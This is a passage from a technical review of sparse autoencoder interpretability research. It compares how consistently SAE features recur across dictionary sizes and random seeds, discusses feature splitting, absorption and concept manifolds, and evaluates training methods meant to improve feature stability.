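Of the 1,536 features, 657 (43%) were novel. One fires on the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest neighbours in the small SAE. On inputs where this feature fires, the small SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the large SAE. Adding all the novel features cut the small SAE's error by almost 10%. The large SAE's error is 18% lower than the small SAE's original error, so the novel features account for roughly half the improvement and the swaps for the rest.

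Noise between runs probably explains little of the 43%. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of features had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. However, their GPT-2 SAEs use a sparsity penalty. Large TopK SAEs agree much less across seeds, so a feature that looks novel in one may only reflect a different random start.

The novel share also depends on the cosine threshold used to classify features as novel. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, inserted features stopped helping at a cosine of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarises the stitching work as showing that about a third of features are novel when the dictionary doubles in size, which is lower than the 43% for the smallest pair.

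### Decomposing features with a second SAE

Some reconstruction features in the larger SAEs were each close to several features of the smaller SAE. Splitting can't explain this, since a split feature should have one parent. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger SAE had merged features. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give every combination its own feature and describe the same square with one active feature. The nine features add no new information, but they score better on sparsity because fewer are active at a time.

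A meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, can be used to look for merged features. One meta-SAE with a dictionary of 2,304 directions represented each of the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE as a sum of about four of its own, on average. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

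The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each part with the nearest feature from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

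This is good evidence that features in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those components. Almost half of the variance remains unexplained, and the wrong options in the quiz were random features, which are easy to rule out. The decomposition also can't show whether GPT-2 ever uses "Einstein" as a single unit.

### Splitting and absorption

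*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) was the first paper to describe feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. In a larger SAE it split into one feature for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

Splitting need not do much harm, because an analyst can still find the pieces. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a more troublesome variant called feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on certain cases because a more specific feature covers them. Their main example is a Gemma Scope feature that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as well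 aligned with "starts with S" as the general feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of that information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

Sparsity explains why this happens. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", with coefficients $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any number $\lambda$,

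$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p).$$

The two sides are the same vector, so an SAE can use either version without losing accuracy. If both coefficients are 1 on the word "short", setting $\lambda = -1$ makes the coefficient of $p$ zero, so only one feature, $c + p$, is active instead of two. If $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and every direction has length 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41.

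Absorption can occur even when a dictionary has room for every feature. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four features on artificial data built from exactly four true ones. The SAE recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, larger dictionaries and sparser ones had higher absorption rates. Bussmann and colleagues found that absorption appeared as dictionary size increased in SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature SAE had a feature for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

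*Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE too small to represent two related features separately mixes a little of one into the other. Adding a latent for the second feature then produces absorption. The forum post *do sparse autoencoders find true features* notes that as dictionaries grow without limit, training only for reconstruction and sparsity favours splitting features as far as possible, which discards all the structure in the data. Splitting that far would take exponentially many features, so the objective may still give reasonable results at practical sizes.

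Absorption also complicates comparisons between dictionaries. The general feature keeps its decoder direction, so a cosine test would count it as unchanged even though it no longer fires on the same words.

### Features that persist at every larger size

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose that each representation is a sum of a few atomic features from a fixed list, and prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to learn the whole list recovers the most common atomic features. A larger SAE would then learn the same features plus rarer ones.

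The formal guarantee is weak, so the case for a large core rests on measurement. An atom is guaranteed to appear only if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. If frequencies fall off as one over the square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of dictionary size. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, that number is 64 times a constant.

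Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072, on the Gemini embeddings and on embeddings from NVIDIA's Nemotron model. They matched each dictionary's features one-to-one with those of every larger dictionary, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a feature persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. The number of active features, $k$, rose from 32 to 128 as dictionary size increased. As a check, they retrained three of the smaller SAEs with $k = 128$ and compared them with the same larger dictionaries.

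| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries | Gemini | Gemini, $k = 128$ | Nemotron | Nemotron, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Each feature of the smallest SAE must be matched eight times, but a feature of the 32,768-feature SAE only twice, so the larger SAE's 48.5% is less impressive than it looks beside the 59.2%. But much of the shortfall at 32,768 may have little to do with size, since changing only the seed left almost half of those features without a match. At 512, changing only the seed left fewer than a tenth unmatched, so the change of size matters far more there.

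Absorption can change when a feature fires without changing its direction, so Peng and colleagues also matched features by how well their activity correlates across texts. At 4,096 features, this lowered the persistent share from 72.6% to 59.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 66.4% for Nemotron. Some features evidently keep their direction but change when they fire, though most persist by either measure.

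One account of feature splitting is that it is temporary. For example, a model might have a general feature for pets and specific ones for dogs and cats. An SAE with room for one feature learns a blend that fires on all pets. An SAE with room for two learns "dog plus pet" and "cat plus pet", without a general feature. The general feature returns when there is room for three. A Gemini feature for words starting with "a" followed a similar pattern. It fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" in the 512-feature SAE, 24% in the 2,048-feature SAE and 95% in the largest.

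The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs used the same $k$ as the largest. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. But in the table, raising $k$ to 128 lowered persistence in five of the six cases. A higher $k$ seems to help with letter prefixes without making features more persistent in general.

Peng and colleagues disagree with Chanin and colleagues about $\lambda$ partly because they assume different feature strengths. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, every active feature has strength 1, so $\lambda = -1$ works perfectly. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. A negative $\lambda$ would then require a negative coefficient on some inputs, which SAEs do not allow, and full absorption would reduce accuracy. Real SAEs seem to fall in between. *SAEBench*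 (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that absorption is often partial, with the general feature still firing weakly. Even under Peng and colleagues' assumption, a positive $\lambda$ remains possible, so the data can determine when a specific feature fires without determining its exact direction.

### A choice of resolution or a persistent core

Leask and colleagues treat dictionary size as a choice of resolution and advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. When they picked the single best feature for each of eight text classification datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical image analysis, follows the same approach. Its smallest dictionary gave broad, mixed features and its largest gave fragmented ones, many of which never fired, so the researchers chose the middle size.

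If a persistent core of features exists, an analyst could isolate it by training dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the features that match in all of them. The persistence figures are the best evidence for such a core, and *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) adds some support. It reports that, in a network that processes molecules, over 80% of the smaller SAE's features at layer 1 matched a feature in a larger SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.9, though stability varied with depth. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. In its artificial task, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak.

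These readings are largely compatible, because a core of common features can persist across dictionary sizes while the remaining features depend on the size chosen. The evidence is against the stronger claim that any one dictionary is a complete list of features, since more than a quarter of the features fail to persist even in the most favourable row of the table.

Common features are also more likely to be in the core. Peng and colleagues found that, in the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a persistent feature was more frequent than a non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The rare features that matter to safety auditors are therefore less likely to be in the core.

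It is also unclear how far the core extends beyond embeddings. Both Leask and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues studied the residual streams of language models, where most SAE research takes place. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested persistence there, but call doing so a natural next step.

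## What the features that fail to recur are

A feature that appears in one SAE and almost no others could be noise, with no meaning outside the run that produced it. It could also be a real concept that the other runs missed, or one of several equally good ways to describe something that every run found. An auditor can ignore noise, but missed concepts are a reason to train more SAEs, and alternative descriptions are a reason to stop comparing features one at a time.

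Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local minima of the SAE loss. This explains how two runs can learn different features, but not what those features are. They argue against feature absorption as an explanation, because absorption gets worse when fewer features are active, whereas their SAEs agreed less across seeds when more were active.

### Features with good explanations that other runs lack

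Researchers usually have a language model read excerpts on which a feature fires and write a short explanation of the feature. A judge model then uses the explanation to guess which new excerpts make the feature fire, and its accuracy is called the detection score. Paulo and Belrose scored the features of two SAEs this way, using 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per feature. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

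Features that appeared in more seeds had higher explanation scores on average, but many features found in only one SAE also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a low-scoring explanation about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples because one feature in the pair scored high and the other scored low, so the examples don't show how common these features are.

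In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 SAE, about 64% of the unstable features had a detection score above 0.7, compared with about 77% of the stable ones. That threshold is easy to exceed because, as they describe the test, 12 of the 14 excerpts per feature come from places where it fires, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.86. Perfect scores are more informative, and they were 4.5 times as common among stable features.

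Unstable and stable features differ more in their explanations than in their scores. Typical unstable features fire on words starting with "Tor" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones fire on the phrase "so as to" or on reflexive pronouns. Among features scoring above 0.7, the word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a test of 100 features.

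A feature for "Tor" isn't noise in the ordinary sense, because the string really is in the text. Each run may have room for only some of a very long list of such strings and learn a more or less arbitrary subset. If a run drew its 1,600 or so unstable features at random from a list, the list would need at least 32,000 entries to keep the chance that a given feature reappears in another run below 5%. A list that long is plausible for fragments of English words, but nobody has shown that this is why the features fail to recur.

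### How much unstable features contribute

To test how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some features' coefficients to zero and measured how much worse the SAE's reconstruction became. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so removing equal numbers of each would make the stable ones look more important. They therefore removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. By these averages, the unstable group should fire about 60% more often in total.

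Removing the unstable features still reduced the explained variance only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable features reduced it far more. The researchers found the same pattern when they put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. An analyst who cares about GPT-2's overall behaviour therefore loses little by ignoring unstable features. But the test averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters greatly on a few rare inputs would barely affect the result.

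Unstable features seem to have some use for reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from features that recur and trained it a little further, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which would be odd if those directions were useless.

Rare firing is also a poor predictor of instability in a single feature. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features in Pythia-160M appeared in only one seed and the most frequent appeared in every seed, but between these extremes, many features unique to one seed fired more often than features found in all nine SAEs. Lim and colleagues tried to separate stable from unstable features in GPT-2 by frequency alone and did no better than chance. The gap in average firing frequency between stable and unstable features may therefore come mostly from a minority of stable features that fire very often.

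### A shared subspace without shared directions

A group of feature directions spans a subspace, the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding those directions. Two directions span a plane, for example. Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether unstable features from different seeds span the same subspace even though their individual directions differ.

They first measured how many dimensions each group occupies. A singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of directions varies most, with a singular value $\sigma_k$ for the size of each. The effective rank turns these into a dimension count:

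$$\text{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Directions spread evenly over $m$ axes have an effective rank of $m$. When the two groups had equal numbers of features, the unstable group had an effective rank of roughly 500, about 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the stable group had an effective rank of roughly 620, about 81%.

Next, they took the top $r$ axes of the unstable features in one seed and measured how much of another seed's unstable features lay within them. If $P_a$ projects onto the axes from seed $a$, and the columns of $X_s$ are the unstable directions of seed $s$, the share is

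$$\frac{\lVert P_a X_s \rVert^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert^2}.$$

Axes from another seed did almost as well as the seed's own axes. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one seed worked about equally well in another. Unstable features therefore occupy much the same region of the space in every run.

However, the region is not small. Any 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures, on average, about 65% of the squared length of a randomly chosen direction, so the overlap is meaningful mainly when $r$ is much smaller than 500.

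Different sets of feature directions can describe the same data equally well. Suppose one SAE has three features in a plane, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three in the same plane at 60°, 180° and 300°. Although SAE coefficients cannot be negative, either set can produce every vector in the plane using at most two features. Take a vector of length 1 at 30°. The first SAE reconstructs it as 1.155 times its 0° direction plus 0.577 times its 120° direction. The second uses the same two coefficients on its 60° and 300° directions. Both reconstructions are exact and have the same number of active features and the same L1 penalty. But no feature in one SAE has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so none of them count as matches at the usual threshold. If the data fill the plane evenly, the two sets have the same average loss.

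Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give a condition that rules this out. For a matrix $D$ of feature directions and some small $\delta$, they require

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for any coefficients $z$ on the features active on two inputs taken together. In other words, features that occur together must be close to perpendicular. The three directions in the plane fail badly. They add up to zero, so coefficients of (1, 1, 1) have a squared length of 3 but produce nothing.

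Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. They summed eight features to make each data point and trained TopK SAEs on the data from several seeds. The learned features for the 80 generic directions reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true ones. Those for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched poorly, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

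Rotation within a plane does not fully explain this result. If an SAE had learned 20 directions spread around the plane, almost any direction in another run would have had a neighbour within the 46-degree threshold. The SAEs must have placed fewer features in the plane or mixed in directions from outside it.

The 20 true features were still partly recoverable. The researchers took data points with exactly one active unstable feature, subtracted what the stable features explained, and grouped what was left into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. But this method requires knowing how many features to look for, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

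The experiment shows that a shared low-dimensional region is enough to produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features in a real model may have other sources.

### Concepts that lie on curves

A similar ambiguity arises if a concept occupies a curved region, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports many manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface with hue varying around it. Moving activations gradually from the centre of one day's cluster to the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, so these shapes affect its output.

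An SAE can represent a loop in two main ways. It can use what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, where the span of a small fixed group of features contains the whole loop. Or it can tile the loop with features that each fire on one stretch. Tiling is called shattering if the stretches barely overlap, and dilution if many redundant features overlap. The SAEs they trained on Llama mostly showed dilution, and needed many more features to reconstruct a manifold than it has dimensions. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some features that fired on a particular last digit, and so every ten years, and others that encoded the decade.

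When SAE features tile a quantity that varies smoothly, one set of boundaries between tiles may be as good as another, and a different seed could put them elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability. But their main experiments compare types of SAE rather than seeds, so they support the claim that SAEs tile manifolds but don't measure how much the tiles move when an SAE is retrained.

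They also found that features from the same manifold don't always point in similar directions. Cosine similarity failed to group the features for days, colours and temperature correctly, but measuring which features fire together succeeded. Matching single features by cosine could therefore make two sets of features that each cover the same loop well look unrelated.

However, low overlap alone isn't evidence that the descriptions are equally valid, because noisy training would produce it too. *PhysSAE* concludes that they are equally valid from SAEs in which only 1% to 2% of features matched across seeds at a cosine above 0.7. The average cosine after matching was about 0.35 in a space of 128 dimensions, where the closest of 512 random directions to a given one typically has a cosine of about 0.27.

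### Explanations for a network that has learned nothing

A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, so it is a useful control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features were unstable, but automatic explanations of the features could still get high detection scores.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random ones of the same mean and variance. A language model then explained 100 features from each SAE. The explanations' scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in smaller models. Scores fell to about chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained weights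 but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

That last control suggests why the explanations work. A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, and some of that pattern persists through its layers. An SAE can then learn a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while features from later layers of trained networks fired on a wider range.

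Even training the SAE may add little to its features' explanation scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values, and their features scored nearly as high as those of fully trained SAEs. Two SAEs with different random decoders would share almost no features by the cosine test, yet both could have a full set of convincing explanations.

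A good explanation therefore shows that some pattern in the text predicts when a feature fires, but it is weak evidence that the network learned or uses that pattern. The Supreme Court feature may be a concept that the other runs missed, but its score of 0.865 can't establish that. An analyst would also want to know whether the feature recurs and how removing it affects the network's output.

### Predicting stability from a single run

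Lim and colleagues use six statistics from a single run to predict which features recur. Together, the statistics have an AUROC of 0.869, which is the chance that they rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one. The table gives the AUROC of each statistic alone and how much the combined AUROC falls when that statistic is removed.

| Statistic | Alone | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
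| Crowding: mean cosine with the ten nearest features | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Increase in reconstruction error without the feature | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| How often it fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

The second row agrees with the masking experiment on GPT-2, since features that matter more to reconstruction are more likely to recur. The first row surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected isolated directions to appear in every seed, and directions in crowded regions to have room to rotate.

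Crowded features do not seem to recur only because they have more directions nearby to match. When the second dictionary was randomly rotated, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance.

The subspace account suggests a subtler worry, that a feature's match in another seed is a different feature with a similar direction. The activity correlations described earlier count against this, because a stable feature fires on much the same tokens as its match but not as its second-best match. With 64 active features, the correlation with the match was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features, the highest of any tenth, and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. This is good evidence that a stable feature and its match are the same feature.

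The check is much weaker evidence against a shared subspace as the cause of instability, because it covers only features that recur, while Gerasimov and colleagues use the subspace to explain the ones that don't. The crowding result doesn't conflict with their account either, because features can share a subspace with few dimensions without having close neighbours. The three directions in the plane, for example, are as far apart as they can be, so they are isolated by this measure, but they are still free to rotate.

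### Removing a feature and its match

Matching directions and matching activity still leave open whether two features have the same effect on the network. Li's removal test, described earlier, addresses this for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output from removing a feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match in another seed's SAE, the error over a set of images is

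$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

The limit for a pass is an error of 0.25, so the two effects can differ by at most half the size of the first. A second removal with no effect would have an error of 1, and one with an unrelated effect of the same size would have an error of about 2. An effect in the same direction as the first but half as strong would just pass. Changing the limit to 0.1 or 0.5 did not change the ranking of the settings.

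| Setting | Active features | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

A strong match here has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder, which is close to the test for a shared feature. No weaker match passed that test in any of these settings. The SAEs with the most active features also had the fewest strong matches, as in the language models, but the settings differ in other ways.

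Chance is an unlikely explanation. No pair passed with shuffled partners, and none passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. The shuffled control is more convincing because the SAEs with random directions also reconstructed less accurately and had more active features.

At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed. A strong match can fail because two features can add the same direction to the activations but on different parts of an image, or with different strength. In the formula given earlier for the error at the layer itself, $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, a cosine $c$ of 0.95 with equal strengths ($r = 1$) and an activity agreement $\rho$ of 0.75 gives 0.58, more than twice the limit. Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders between features. The cosines were exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

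In a related theorem, Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different features on some inputs, so even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. The high activity correlations found by Lim and colleagues suggest that in practice most stable features also have stable coefficients.

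Pairs that agree at the layer usually also agree at the output, but not always. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, on images that Li had not used to select the pair.

Li also tried to replace a feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. This almost never worked for features with only a weak match, with at most 11 passes in any setting. The result seems at first to count against the subspace account, since a second SAE that covers the same subspace should have features that can be combined to replace the missing one.

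But the plane example fails this test too. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, the best weighted sum of the second SAE's three features reproduces one feature of the first with an error of about 0.64. Each feature switches on over a different range of angles, and fixed weights can't correct for the difference. But removing all three features has exactly the same effect in both SAEs. Removing whole groups of unstable features from two SAEs and comparing the results would therefore be a better test of the subspace account.

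## Training methods meant to make features recur

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree better across seeds than TopK SAEs, but at similar sparsity they reconstruct the activations less accurately. Several groups have tried to get this agreement without losing reconstruction accuracy. Some restrict what the dictionary can contain, others change the training objective, and others combine several runs. A few researchers have gone back to studying neurons, which need no learned dictionary.

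### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can point a feature in any direction. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, argue that this freedom lets small changes in the data or the starting weights produce very different dictionaries. Their archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over every activation would be too expensive, so they first sort the activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and average the cluster centres instead. With the centres as the rows of $C$, the dictionary is

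$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a correction of limited size. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed.

On the image model DINOv2, two archetypal dictionaries had a mean cosine similarity of 0.927 after one-to-one matching, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Reconstruction quality was almost the same, with the archetypal dictionaries explaining 89.3% of the variance and the TopK SAEs 89.5%.

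Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this agreement to initialization. The published pseudocode initially sets $W$ to the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ to zero, so the dictionary starts as a copy of the cluster centres. All the runs share those centres and so start with identical dictionaries, while the TopK SAEs in the comparison start from different random ones.

In their first test, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from random initialisations, keeping the same cluster centres. The average distance (1 minus the cosine) between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random initialisations, it ended at about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence between runs.

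Their second test separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. They measured distance as 1 minus the mean cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean better agreement.

| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
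| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

A plain TopK SAE that starts at the cluster centres agrees best of all. Adding the constraint makes both agreement and reconstruction worse.

Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the metric. Cosines measure angles from the origin, and a network's activations often sit in a cloud some distance from it, so directions to different parts of the cloud look similar. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 in Pythia-160M and 0.30 in DINOv2, but fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would solve this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library.

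These tests cover only one class of images (rabbits), one layer of one language model and one set of training settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere. But the original comparison used a different kind of initialization for each method, so it can't show that the constraint produces the agreement. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these tests. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text, which is consistent with the drop from 93.7% to 75.8% in the table.

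The critique does not address the method's other claimed benefits. For example, in artificial images that mix several objects, the best archetypal feature for an object detected it with 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for the best TopK feature.

With a fixed start, anyone who follows the recipe on the same data gets nearly the same dictionary, which saves people from naming features twice. Publishing a random seed has the same benefit. Agreement produced in either way is not evidence that the features belong to the network.

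### Changing what training rewards

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights to the loss. The decoder directions have a fixed length in the language-model experiments, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. With TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed the strict encoder-and-decoder test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

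However, the penalty also killed about 90% of the features. With 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Smaller dictionaries usually have a higher share of recurring features. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 features to check.

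The baseline stability was also unusually low. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable in ordinary SAEs on the same model, though with a smaller dictionary and a different test. Some of the features that remained under the penalty were also poor. An automatic pipeline produced valid explanations for all 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE, but for only 185 of 300 from the penalised one.

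Another approach is to impose an order on the features. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the SAE to reconstruct well from the first feature alone, from the first two, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\lVert h - \hat h_{1:\ell} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat h_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the active features among the first $\ell$, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to that cut-off. Early features appear in more of these reconstructions, so training pushes the most useful features to the front. A Matryoshka SAE works similarly but uses only a few cut-offs.

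Wang and colleagues prove that the best possible solution recovers the true features in order of frequency. They assume that the data are exact sparse sums of those features with non-negative coefficients, and that no small set of features is linearly dependent. They also assume that the loss is lower when features are ordered by frequency, which may not hold if a rare feature is much stronger than a common one. A fixed order is of limited help here because matching already undoes differences in order, so agreement between runs depends on the feature directions.

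On artificial data with 100 true features, the mean matched cosine between runs rose from 0.57 for a plain SAE to 0.66 for an ordered one. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE's early features agreed better between runs than those of a Matryoshka SAE with random cut-offs, but the advantage disappeared somewhere between features 1,024 and 2,048, and average agreement over all 4,096 features was lower than for either type of Matryoshka SAE tested. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, so the researchers compared checkpoints with similar loss. The ordered SAE would probably be a poor choice for an auditor looking for something rare, because the later, less significant features lose stability.

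Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, instead control how often features fire. Their method, group bias adaptation, divides features into groups and gives each group a target frequency. Each feature has an encoder bias, a number added before the SAE computes whether the feature is active. Training lowers the bias of features that fire too often and raises it for those that fire too rarely, which also keeps features from dying.

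They also prove that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers all the true features. The guarantee holds for data that fit the following description:

- Each activation is a sum of features from one fixed list, with no noise added.
- Only a few features contribute to each activation, and their coefficients are never negative.
- The list can be longer than the activation vector, but only by a polynomial factor.

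The proof also relies on a wide SAE to provide good starting points. Song and colleagues base their argument on a sparse-coding theorem that gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. Chen and colleagues show that a particular training procedure reaches that dictionary. Real activations may not fit the theorem's description of the data, since a concept that lies on a loop, like the days of the week, has no obvious fixed list of directions. In experiments on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report that their method gives more consistent features than benchmark methods, with no loss in the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

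In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose forcing the inner product of each feature's encoder row and decoder column to equal 1. If the activation is exactly one feature's decoder direction, that feature's encoder should return a coefficient of 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and many features end up with encoders almost perpendicular to their decoders.

Two TopK SAEs trained this way on Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features each, had features that matched better across seeds throughout training than those of two ordinary ones. Reconstruction generally improved too, so this looks like the most attractive of the single-run methods. But aligned training also nearly eliminates dead features, which made up about 20% of the features in the smaller ordinary ReLU SAEs. Dead features wouldn't be expected to match anything, so part of the gain may come from having fewer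 of them in the average.

Gerasimov and colleagues weighted errors more heavily in directions where activations vary little, on the theory that the ordinary loss gives too little weight to the unstable features. This reduced instability but substantially lowered explained variance.

### Combining several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues got a better result by leaving the training objective alone and selecting features afterwards:

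1. Train several SAEs that differ only in seed.
2. Go through all their features in turn, and keep a feature only if its cosine with every feature already kept is below 0.7.
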